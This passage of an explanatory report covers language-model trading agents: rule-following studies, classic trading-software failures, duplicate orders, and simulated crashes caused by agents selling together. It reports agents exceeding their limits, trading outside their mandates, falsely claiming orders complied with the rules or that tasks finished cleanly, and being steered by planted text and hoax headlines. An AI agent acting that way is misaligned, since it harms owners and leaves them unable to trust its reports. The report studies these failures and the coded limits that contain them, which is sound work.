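In one example, an earlier model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, traded in a market where prices may move no more than 10% a day. The agent wrote that the stock had risen by 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band". It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and wrote that the order complied with all the rules, but the code rejected it. Such explanations can also mislead a second model. Claude Fable, acting as a checker, was more likely to accept a forbidden order after reading the trader's reasons for it. An explicit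 instruction to check the rules reduced this error.

Some of the original prompts left out details that an agent needed, such as how many of its shares it had bought that day, but these omissions don't seem to explain most of the failures. When Luo and colleagues supplied the missing details, the code still rejected 7.8% of Astra's orders and 12.3% of Claude Fable's, though the data for this comparison are limited.

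*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models for 30 days at live prices with pretend money. The prompt separated hard constraints from softer preferences and specified which took priority. GPT-5.4's pass rate on the hard constraints was only 68%. On a combined score for constraints and preferences, the models ranged from 0.61 for Qwen3-Max to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both earned about 5.7% or 5.8% over the month, but DeepSeek scored 0.85 for following the rules and GPT-5.4 scored 0.63. An owner who looked only at the balance would not have seen this difference.

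### Why agents overstep

Agents sometimes overreach because their instructions are ambiguous. In public trading contests such as Alpha Arena, models have made "wildly different decisions when given identical instructions", according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). An instruction such as "Outperform the market" doesn't specify which assets to trade, when to exit or how much the agent may lose, so each model decides for itself. Even the same model may decide differently each time. When Barton and colleagues repeated saved situations three times and required a trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of cases, and two Qwen models did so in about 90–95%. A changed choice isn't necessarily a mistake, since several trades can satisfy a vague strategy, but it makes the agent hard to predict from a trial run. Clearer wording should help, if owners can supply it.

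Clear wording doesn't help if the agent works from the wrong rules. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. The old text presumably survived in the agent's notes. The agents that justified sales with an invented "Rule A" had a similar problem. Giving the model the current rules at each turn and labelling old notes as history should help, which is roughly what worked before the launch of DX Terminal Pro. But more memory can make matters worse. In DXAP, agents that wrote to memory more often tended to earn less, though the correlation was weak.

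An agent under pressure to perform may knowingly break a rule that is in its prompt. GPT-4's insider trade is the classic example. Milder pressure may matter too. In Luo and colleagues' simulation, the code rejected 14.6% of Astra's orders when the prompt gave it an aggressive personality and 3.2% when it gave it a conservative one, compared with 28.8% and 9.0% for Kimi K3. The aggressive and conservative agents faced different price paths, so personality may not explain the whole difference. Outside trading, the way a prompt describes consequences can also have a large effect. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) cites an experiment in which reversing the stated consequence of a task cut one model's mislabelling from 74.4% to 3.3%.

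An owner can remove some of this pressure by not mentioning ruin or maximum profit. Trading losses will still add to it, since an agent can see that its account is down 30% without being told.

Finally, someone other than the owner may plant text that misleads the agent. The model reads the owner's instructions and outside material in the same form, and it can mistake a false claim in that material for a fact, as with the false Nvidia headline, or for an order. In one study that Ren and colleagues survey, a rival changed an agent's pricing by altering only how market data was presented, leaving every number correct. In another, small changes to an agent's records led to highly concentrated positions and large drawdowns. Better-worded instructions offer little protection because the attacker can adapt to them. In one set of tests, an agent with rules in its prompt still accepted 20 of 36 unauthorised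 actions.

These causes can overlap, and the trade log often won't show which one led to a trade. An oversized purchase could come from a vague mandate, a forgotten limit, an attempt to win back losses or a planted story. A cap on order size would block the purchase in all four cases.

### What good compliance leaves unprotected

Solid evidence shows that agents follow clear numbers well. In DX Terminal Pro, agents spent about 2% of their available ether per trade on the lowest trade-size setting and about 95% on the highest. Owners whose instructions included exit conditions or specific changes to the settings made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who just asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. Those owners may have been better traders to begin with, but they also gave the agent specific instructions it could carry out.

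The strongest case that agents keep to their limits comes from Hygentra, which sells agentic trading. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,627 positions that the company's own four agents closed between February and August 2026. About 18% involved real orders, and the rest were simulated at live prices. Each position had a declared stop-loss, and 97.5% of gross losses fell within the declared stops. The agents didn't widen their stops or trade more often after losing, which many human traders do.

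This is encouraging, but it is mostly evidence about a model combined with ordinary code. The model chose the asset, direction, stop and target, and a separate engine carried out the exits. Once a stop was in place, the model didn't have to decide to sell. The engine also failed for 12 days in August, when a configuration setting disabled its stop-loss and profit-taking functions during a technical migration.

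Agents kept to the limit of five open positions in 23 of 24 runs. In the remaining run, the agent reached seven positions and stayed above five for 28 days. That agent was also the most profitable of the four, so its results gave little reason to look for a problem. The log also contains 165 positions, about 6% of the total, in two cryptocurrencies that weren't on the declared list of assets. The five tests of rule-following don't cover this, so an agent could pass all of them while trading something outside its mandate.

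Following every rule protects an agent only against the risks that the rules cover. *PortBench* (Ren et al., 2026) gave models investor profiles that limited their holdings. The conservative profile, for instance, allowed at most 40% in shares and crypto and required at least 40% in bonds and cash. Models that followed every rule still suffered large drawdowns when the benchmark tested them on periods of market stress.

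An average compliance rate is also easy to misread, because most orders come nowhere near a limit. If an agent may put no more than 20% of an account into one company, a hundred purchases of 1% each, spread over many companies, would count as a hundred successes without testing the rule. The owner needs to know how often the agent stops when the next order would take a holding past 20%, particularly after a loss or a dramatic headline.

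Even a low failure rate makes a breach likely over many orders. If errors are independent, an agent that breaks a limit with 1% of its orders and places ten orders a day has about an 88% chance of at least one breach in a month of 21 trading days. Real errors probably cluster, so more months would pass without a breach, but the months with breaches would have more of them.

The loss from a breach can be far larger than the gain from a compliant trade. In the options spread with strikes of $100 and $95, each successful trade earns $100. An agent that leaves out the protective put once in 20 trades complies 95% of the time, but if the stock falls to $80 on that one trade, the $1,900 loss cancels the income from the other 19.

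## What does speed do to a trading error?

A single options trade with a missing leg can cost $1,900, and an agent that repeats the mistake can multiply that loss many times before anybody stops it. The two best-documented examples of repeated or fast-moving errors, at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, involved conventional trading software rather than language models. Regulators published almost minute-by-minute accounts of both.

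### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a US broker whose trades made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure to SMARS, the program that split incoming orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

The New York Stock Exchange planned to launch a programme for retail orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

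Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check, so nobody noticed that the eighth server still had only the old code.

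The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the open, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth kept trading for orders that were already complete. SMARS turned 212 small retail orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the 212 orders were complete, but SMARS never received this information.

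Knight's senior staff saw large positions building up at the market open in an internal account with a $2 million limit. That limit wasn't connected to the software that sent orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and short positions of about $3.15 billion. At the average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in about one second.

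Knight's technology team had no procedure for such an incident and looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made things worse because Power Peg was still on those servers too, and incoming orders now activated it. Knight lost more than $460 million. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

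### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

At Citigroup, a person made the original mistake and had several chances to catch it. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader at the bank's London arm wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the order screen's field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the basket's value. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

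Several fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader checked only a different one, which depended on an outside price feed that was down. The system substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the firm's other main UK regulator, counts 65 hard blocks among them, which a trader couldn't override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. The hard blocks removed 58 of the orders, worth $248 billion. A final screen gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

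The London desk's hard blocks set a limit of $2 billion for each stock, but no hard block covered the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had had a block for whole baskets since 2013, and its limit was $4 billion at the time of the error. The same block in London would have cancelled the entire basket.

After a few more rejections, orders worth $189 billion reached an algorithm that spreads a sale over the day. Its slow pace, together with controls that suspended 242 of the orders, limited sales to $1.4 billion, less than 1% of the total.

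The team that normally monitored these trades was on leave and had handed over to another desk a few minutes earlier. That desk received 284 alerts about very large orders and didn't escalate them. When European markets began to fall, its staff phoned other desks and checked newswires to find out why. A separate monitoring team e-mailed the desk about the orders 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled them.

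At 09:07 the trader noticed that the desk's position was hugely negative when it should have been positive, and cancelled the order at 09:10:30 after several attempts. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined the firm about £61.6 million in total.

### Loss and the time to stop

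The basic arithmetic of a repeated error is simple. If an agent sends *r* bad orders a minute for *T* minutes, it sends *r* × *T* of them. If each one loses *c* dollars on average, then

loss = *r* × *c* × *T*.

Suppose an agent is stuck in a loop that sends 40 orders a minute and loses $15 on each, for a total loss of $600 a minute. The last column shows the loss if the agent sends 80 orders a minute instead.

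| What stops the agent | Time at 40 a minute | Bad orders | Loss | Loss at 80 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coded cap of 20 orders | 30 seconds | 20 | $300 | $300 |
| A check that takes four minutes | 4 minutes | 160 | $2,400 | $4,800 |
| A person who notices after 45 minutes | 45 minutes | 1,800 | $27,000 | $54,000 |

A cap on the number of orders keeps the agent's speed from affecting the loss from a trading error. If a check or a person has to stop the error instead, a faster agent loses more money because it places more orders in the meantime.

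Knight's 4 million trades lost about $115 each on average. At that average, stopping after four minutes would have limited the loss to about $41 million, and stopping after 20 trades would have limited it to $2,300.

The time *T* includes noticing the error, working out what is wrong and stopping it. The Citigroup trader took about 11 minutes to notice and another three and a half to cancel. Knight's senior staff saw the positions at the open, yet the orders continued for 45 minutes because nobody knew which system to disconnect. Better monitoring therefore helps only if the person watching can also stop the orders.

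Real losses can be larger than the formula suggests. Knight's own orders moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. The loss per order probably grew as the orders continued. When they stopped, Knight still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions, which could keep losing money until it closed them.

A cap on the number of orders also leaves their size unlimited. Citigroup's trader entered a single basket, so the firm needed a limit on value. An agent with a cap of 20 orders and a limit of $1,000 per order can put at most $20,000 into the wrong trades. But the order cap would also block legitimate trades if an owner wanted to rebalance 30 holdings, which takes 30 orders.

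FINRA's *Market Access* also notes that electronic errors can do damage quickly and are much harder to mitigate once they happen. This is the main argument for checking orders before they reach the market.

### Too slow to decide, too fast to review

Language-model agents are much slower than Knight's router. Even a light model takes hundreds of milliseconds to respond, according to Xia and colleagues, and a step of explicit reasoning takes seconds. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) puts the total decision time of TradingAgents, a widely used academic design, at more than four minutes, compared with under a tenth of a second for ordinary algorithmic trading.

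Most of the time a language model takes to place an order goes into deciding what to do. Once the model has decided, sending the order takes one short tool call. A model can also put several calls into one response, and the software around it may repeat failed calls automatically. At 40 orders a minute, a person reviewing each one would have 1.5 seconds to read it, compare it with the mandate and reject it.

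### Old prices and late exits

An agent that reasons slowly often acts on outdated prices. Suppose an agent reads that ROAR costs $50, reasons for four minutes and sends a market order for 10 shares. If the price has risen to $52, the agent pays $520 instead of $500. A limit order at $50 would prevent the overpayment.

A limit order doesn't help if the price has fallen to $44 on bad news. The order goes through immediately, and the agent buys shares based on an analysis that the news has made outdated. The low price may look like a bargain in the trade log.

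*LiveTradeBench* (2025) delayed the trades that models had chosen, and the delays consistently hurt performance. The experiment was meant to show that the models weren't guessing at random. The result suggests they weren't, but it also means that whatever insight they had went out of date.

Published results can hide the cost of delayed execution. In *Beyond Agent Architecture*, Yao and Zheng (2026) audited 30 studies of language-model trading. They warn that a strategy may look strong if its orders get the same closing price that produced the signal, but weaker if they get the next available price. By their coding, only seven of the 30 studies state clearly when an order executes.

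A system can also use old data when slow reasoning isn't the cause. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but had no general way to detect stale data.

Delays are most expensive when an agent is trying to get out of a position. Suppose an agent holds the 40 ROAR shares bought at $50, with an instruction to sell if the price falls to $45. It checks the price every five minutes and needs another minute to reason and place the order. If the price drops through $45 just after a check and keeps falling by 50 cents a minute, the agent sells six minutes later at $42. The loss is $320 instead of the intended $200. A stop order already placed with the broker would avoid this delay because it triggers without the model.

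Some designs guard against outdated information. The bots in *Trade in Minutes!* (2025) fetch their positions directly from the exchange instead of relying on memory, check whether the price has moved too far, and regularly clear leftover orders.

### Duplicate orders after a timeout

Suppose an agent orders 10 shares and the connection times out before the broker replies. The order may never have arrived, it may have gone through with only the reply lost, or it may still be on its way. If the agent sends the order again, it ends up with 10 shares in the first case and 20 in the other two.

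The extra shares matter more with leverage. If a duplicate order doubles a $5,000 position backed by $1,000, and the exchange allows it, a 10% price fall loses the whole $1,000 instead of $500.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents make this mistake in 25,930 trials with nine recent models and six simulated services, such as billing and e-mail. None of the services was a broker, but the problem is the same. The agents had instructions to perform every action exactly once.

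When an action had gone through and only the reply was lost, six leading models usually checked before trying again, and they duplicated the action in just 0.5% of cases. The rate was 56% when the original request was still on its way, because the agents checked, found nothing and sent it again. It was 74% when the network itself delivered a request twice, because the agent receives an ordinary success message and has no reason to check.

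Better reasoning can't fully solve the problem of the late request. Until the original order arrives, a late order looks the same to the agent as a lost one: a timeout, then no trade in the account. If the agent never resends the order, it fails whenever the original was lost, but if it does resend, it creates a duplicate whenever the original arrives later. Waiting before checking the account works only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. In Li's main experiment, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a late request still duplicated it.

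Agents made fewer duplicates when they had no way to check their actions. The rate was 13%, compared with roughly 30% for similar actions they could look up, because agents without a lookup usually asked a human operator, while those with one trusted what they saw. In 90% of the trials with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so an owner can't rely on the agent's summary to reveal a double order.

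The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request so that the service carries it out only once, even if it arrives several times. When Li made every service accept these keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Most of the remaining duplicates occurred because the agent had sent the first request without a key.

Letting the model choose the retry key is risky. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, a valid key for retrying a software task and showed an invalid key next to it. The model retried safely in 39 of 40 cases when the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models made no mistakes in the same test.

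*Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026), an open-source trading framework, treats a timed-out order as unresolved and checks it against the broker's records before sending anything again. For orders to Alpaca, it saves an identifier before making the call so that it can later match the order to the broker's records.

### Retry loops

Automatic retries can make duplicate actions more common. Many software libraries repeat a failed request up to three times without telling the program that made it. When Li added this behaviour, the share of trials in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

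A longer loop can start if the agent never receives the information that should make it stop. Suppose an agent has to raise its holding in ROAR from 30 to 40 shares, and the portfolio display lags by a few minutes. The agent buys 10 shares, still sees 30, and buys 10 more. Each decision is reasonable given what the agent can see. Power Peg failed in much the same way, because the part of Knight's system that tracked whether orders were complete was not connected to the part that was trading.

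*AllPath* (2026) describes a working trading agent that kept retrying for two and a half hours because a program it needed for options trading was missing. Code contained the fault. One lesson the paper records is that such an outage needs its own alert, separate from routine errors on individual orders. Knight's 97 unread e-mails support this.

### Documented errors by AI agents

There are few reliable public accounts of an AI agent sending a wrong trade or transfer, but this is only weak evidence that such errors are rare. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compared the disclosures of five retail platforms that offer trading agents and found that all five put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. A platform therefore has little reason to publish a customer's loss.

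The best-documented case is a transfer of crypto tokens on 22 February 2026 by an agent called Lobstar Wilde. Its owner, an OpenAI employee who writes as pashpashpash, had given it a wallet with $50,000 and permission to trade (*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*). Strangers created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply (about 52 million tokens). The agent got into the habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who asked for money online.

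Then the agent's session crashed because the name of a tool call exceeded the AI provider's 200-character limit. The owner started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. The agent picked up its habit of giving away tokens again but did not learn that it already owned 52 million of them. When a stranger asked for about $320, the agent bought around $300 of the token, looked at its balance, assumed it had just bought all of it, and sent the stranger everything.

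The owner valued the tokens at roughly $450,000, while Finder gives the agent's estimate as about $250,000. SolanaFloor reports that the recipient sold them for around $40,000, probably because the market was too thin to absorb so many at once. The owner's explanation is detailed and plausible, but it comes from someone whose agent earned fees from the publicity.

Unlike Knight's loss, this one happened in a single transfer, too fast for anybody to react. A cap on the number of transfers would not have helped, but a coded limit of $500 per transfer would have. Comparing the balance before and after the purchase would also have helped, because the agent sent about 1,500 times what it had just bought.

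## What happens when many agents react to the same event?

Lobstar Wilde's mistake cost one owner a wallet full of tokens. When many agents make the same mistake at once, their combined orders can also move the price and cause losses for investors who have never used an agent.

Suppose 400 agents each hold 300 shares of a $100 stock, and each either sells them all or buys 300 more. If each decides independently, as if by coin toss, most of the orders cancel out and the net order is usually a few thousand shares. If all 400 sell, the net order is 120,000 shares, worth $12 million. Each account still sells only 300 shares, so a limit on order size wouldn't reveal anything unusual.

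### Why separate agents place the same order

Agents can end up on the same side of a trade because they run on the same model, read the same news or follow similar instructions. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 200 agents with pretend money at live prices for seven trading days in October. All 50 agents that used Anthropic's Opus 5.5 bought TSM, a Taiwanese chipmaker, 46 of them on the first day. Ten of the 50 could not communicate with other agents, and five of those ten bought at the same price in the same second.

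All 200 agents had the same basic brief and tools, which probably explains some of the agreement. The model also affected how they invested. Agents on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol kept an average of 82% of their money in a fund that tracks 500 large US companies, compared with 6% for agents on Grok 4.6.

Communication sometimes made agents more alike. Outside that fund, the average pair of isolated DeepSeek agents had 14% of their money in the same holdings. In groups whose agents could read each other's posts or notes, the figure was 30–40%. But in one Grok group, at least five agents called their peers' stocks crowded or wrote that they wouldn't copy them, and the overlap stayed close to that of the isolated group. Each combination of model and communication type had only one group of ten agents, so some of these differences could be chance.

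Using models from different companies may not help much. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each agent's trade into a response to mispricing (the gap between the price and what the stock is really worth) and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then for *N* agents the variance of the average remainder is

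(1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ².

The part divided by *N* shrinks as the group grows, because independent errors cancel out. The ρσ² term stays the same however many agents there are. When seven models responded to 64 invented market scenarios, σ² was 0.021 and ρσ² was about 0.010, so ρ was roughly 0.5. Averaging eight models would cut the variance to about 0.003 if they were independent, but with this correlation it only falls to about 0.011.

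Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, and it made no significant difference whether both models came from the same company. The evidence is fairly thin, since all 21 pairs come from the same seven models. Some of the correlation may be harmless, because several models could sensibly respond in the same way to the price trends and analysts' views included in the scenarios.

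### The 2010 Flash Crash and two hoaxes

Automated traders amplified a crash long before language models existed. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered within the hour. Unlike the Knight Capital incident, this crash didn't require a software malfunction. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* recounts that high-frequency traders bought from a large sell programme, then passed those holdings back and forth among themselves. As volatility rose, the market became thinner, so each further sale moved the price more. Nearly $1 trillion of market value disappeared within minutes.

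False news can also start a crash. In 2000, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex wiped out $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes. In 2013, somebody hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report. Automated systems traded on it before anyone had checked it, and US shares lost $136 billion in minutes.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* is probably the most detailed study of whether language-model agents could repeat such crashes. It rates published designs, audits their code, measures how three models respond to false news, and puts agents that behave like those models into a simulated market.

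### Fifteen designs and seven code releases

The researchers selected 15 academic trading agents from 127 candidate papers. Two experts rated each design on the nine criteria of a framework called FARSIGHT. Four criteria cover whether the agent can anticipate a market crash, react quickly, limit its losses and recover afterwards. The other five cover security, including false news, planted instructions and the harm a hijacked agent could do to others.

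No design got full marks on any of the crash criteria, and 39 of the 60 crash ratings were zero. None of the papers describes a way to stop trading without waiting for the model. None describes a system that both records where its news came from and checks it against a second source. A zero means only that the paper doesn't describe the safeguard, and academic papers often leave out engineering of this kind.

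The designs are also similar. Fourteen of the 15 read news, and 12 used a model from the GPT-4 family when their papers came out. Some have since moved to newer models. TradingAgents, which has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, now uses GPT-6 Sol by default, so many of its users may well be running the same model on similar news.

Seven of the designs have an official code release. Claude Sonnet 5.5 audited each release three times. It had access to the papers' ratings, which may have influenced its audits. The code and the paper were rated the same in 39 of 63 cases. The code was rated better in 21 cases, largely because none of the releases can send an order to a broker, a protection that lasts only until someone connects one to a real account.

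None of the seven enforces a stop-loss, position limit or drawdown limit outside the model. Some safeguards exist only in the papers. QuantAgent's release lacks the risk agent and stop-loss that its paper describes, and FinMem's cautious mode is inactive. ContestTrade runs Python code from the model's reply directly on the user's computer, so a planted headline could do worse damage than causing a bad trade.

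The researchers report that TradingAgents took a median of more than 240 seconds to make a decision over five runs in its fastest configuration. They used this figure to set the pace of the agents in their simulation.

### How three models traded on false news

The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash a position of 300 shares and asked each model for a single buy, sell or hold order. The 108 situations varied the stock, the recent price change and whether the position was already losing money. Half also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. Each model answered three times per situation.

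DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. Almost every sale covered the whole position.

The models differed much more when only the price moved. Luna never traded. DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if the position was already losing money, and did so in 89% of answers after a 6% fall. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired the shares, but sometimes sold if they were losing money.

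The researchers then replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets, using a different company's name for Emulex.

| Share of answers that sold | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, 2013 | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Report of a Pentagon explosion, 2023 | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Fake Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

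Luna usually replied that the Associated Press and Pentagon reports needed confirmation. Gemini was cautious about the Associated Press tweet only when it named Barack Obama, as the original did. Gemini sold in 28% of its answers to that version, and most of the others mentioned the 2013 hack or called the story a hoax. When the researchers changed the name to "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of answers. It probably recognised the story from its training data, which wouldn't help it with a new hoax.

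### A simulated market with 400 agents

The simulation covers one hour of trading, second by second, in a single stock with a true value of $100. Value traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above, at a rate of 80 shares a second for each dollar of mispricing. In a calm market, each share sold lowers the price by $0.0004. When the price is volatile, the effect is up to five times as large, to imitate the thin market of 2010.

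These numbers determine how much selling the market can absorb. If a trader sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the price should settle about $2.50 below the true value, because at that price the value traders buy 200 shares a second. In the simulation, the price falls by 2.6%. A larger sell programme, designed to resemble the one in the 2010 flash crash, sells 220,000 shares in five minutes and lowers the price by 9.2%.

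Each agent holds 300 shares and decides once every 240 seconds whether to buy, sell or hold, with the probabilities measured for its model. Agents decide at different moments, and when one sells, it sells its whole position in one order. The researchers ran each setting 50 times and counted any fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

Without agents, the false SEC headline lowered the price by 0.1%. It caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92% of runs with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run had a flash crash, whichever model the agents used.

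With 400 agents, the price falls by about 9.6%. Together the agents hold 120,000 shares, as many as the ten-minute programme sold, but their orders arrive within about four minutes. The price recovers soon afterwards, but the agents have already sold at low prices, and their investors lose an average of 5.2% of their holdings. Anyone who sold the stock short before posting the headline profits without hacking any of the agents.

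DeepSeek agents also made crashes worse without any false news. With 400 of them in the market, the 2.6% fall grew to 6.7% and the 2010-sized crash deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. Gemini agents deepened the second crash only to 10.8%. Luna agents had no effect on it because they don't trade on price changes alone.

### Testing the controls

The researchers tested three controls that the published designs lack, as well as the pause that US exchanges already use. The table shows the average maximum fall in price.

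| With 400 DeepSeek agents | False headline | Ten-minute selling | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt without a model call | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Source corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| *No agents in the market* | *0.1%* | *2.6%* | *9.2%* |

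The halt blocks the agents' orders for ten minutes if the price falls within one minute by three times the typical one-minute move in a calm market, or roughly 20 cents in this simulation. Ordinary code applies the rule, so it takes effect while the models are still reasoning and also blocks orders already on their way.

The halt causes false alarms. In an hour without any shock, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Raising the threshold from three to five times the typical move reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5. At the higher threshold, the halt combined with the loss limits still prevented most of the damage.

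The hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. They work well when agents sell because the price is falling, since most agents reach the loss limit before their sales can deepen the fall. They work less well against a false headline, because agents sell on the news before they have lost anything. Even with the limits in place, 6% of the false-headline runs crashed.

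Source corroboration makes an agent wait for a second source to confirm a headline before acting on it. This stops the false headline completely but does nothing when agents react to prices. The second source has to be independent. If the check fails for half of the 400 agents, for example because one outlet copied another, the market crashes in 88% of runs. The four real hoaxes came through a wire service, a hacked news account and fake verified accounts, so checking the source's name would probably have let all four through.

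US exchanges use a pause called Limit Up-Limit Down for large stocks. In the simulated version, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

In 300 runs with the false headline, the pause never started. The agents' orders arrive over several minutes, so the average falls along with the price. For example, if a stock falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, its five-minute average is $96.80. The lower boundary is then $91.96, which the price hasn't reached.

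The pause did help in the 2010-sized crash, where it was triggered about twice per run and reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%, but it can't replace controls on the agents.

### Halting an agent or selling its position

In the simulation, when the researchers enforced the 3% loss limit with a stop-loss, making agents sell at that loss instead of halting, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. For one small account, a stop-loss often works.

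The first agents to reach the limit sell, which lowers the price and pushes more agents past their limits. Their sales lower it further. If all 400 agents sold in the same second, their 120,000 shares would lower the price by $48 even at the calm-market rate. The value traders buy far too slowly to prevent this.

An agent that halts keeps its shares and adds nothing to the selling. The simulation favours halting because the price always returns to $100, so the researchers also tested true news that lowered the stock's value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price 9.6–11.1% below the new value, and their investors did 4.2–5.9 percentage points worse than if they had held on. With the halt and the loss limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. Investors still bore the 8% loss but avoided selling near the bottom.

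The simulation's assumptions probably explain much of why the stop-loss collapse was so large. Real buyers would presumably step in before a sound stock lost half its value.

Halting also has shortcomings that the simulation leaves out. The exchange may still liquidate a halted agent's leveraged position, which is another forced sale. An agent that halts after selling an uncovered option still carries that option's risk. For such positions, the limit has to apply before the agent opens them.

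### Why faster agents made the crash worse

When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 120 seconds instead of every 240, the 2010-sized crash deepened from 17.3% to 24.6%. At 60 seconds, it reached 35.9%. The agents reacted to the fall sooner and sold over a shorter time, so the value traders had absorbed less of the selling before the agents decided again.

A single fast agent might exit its position before the others, but that advantage disappears when all the agents are equally fast. The fall stayed at 9.2% with the halt and the loss limits in place, even with 60-second decisions.

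### How far the simulation applies

The headline crash still occurred under most changes to the set-up. Mixing the three models barely helped, and 200 agents still crashed the market in 92% of runs. Giving the agents five different investor personalities cut this to 4%, but 400 agents with the same mix of personalities crashed the market every time. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders also protected the market from 200 agents but not from 400.

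Timing made the biggest difference. When each agent had its own decision cycle of 60 to 600 seconds, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, though 600 agents crashed it in 97%. Real agents don't share a clock, so this setup is probably more realistic.

Some of the results depend on only nine answers from each model for each market state. When the researchers resampled those answers, the crash with 400 DeepSeek agents stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%. But with 800 Gemini agents, the share of runs in which ten-minute selling became a flash crash ranged from 0% to 100%, so that result is weak evidence about Gemini. The headline crash has stronger support. In a further check, Luna made 10,003 live decisions inside the simulation, and the market crashed in 14 of 15 runs.

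The number of agents needed to cause a crash depends on the size of the market. The simulated stock is thinly traded. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run, which the researchers point out is about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts in September.

The comparison is much less alarming when measured in money. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of one stock, so 1,500 of them hold $45 million. That is about 18% of the $250 million that Robinhood reported in all its agent accounts in October. A crash in a small stock that is popular with agents seems possible today, but a crash in a large company's shares would take far more money.

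The simulated agents are also very simple. They have no memory and can't look for an SEC announcement before selling, and nobody in the simulation denies the rumour. Xia and colleagues argue that such simulations are better for generating hypotheses than for predicting markets, which seems right here.

### Spread through options and messages

Many agents buying the same options could also move the underlying stock without trading it, because dealers who sell options usually hedge by trading the stock. A dealer who has sold calls buys more shares as the price rises and sells them as it falls, which pushes the price further in the same direction.

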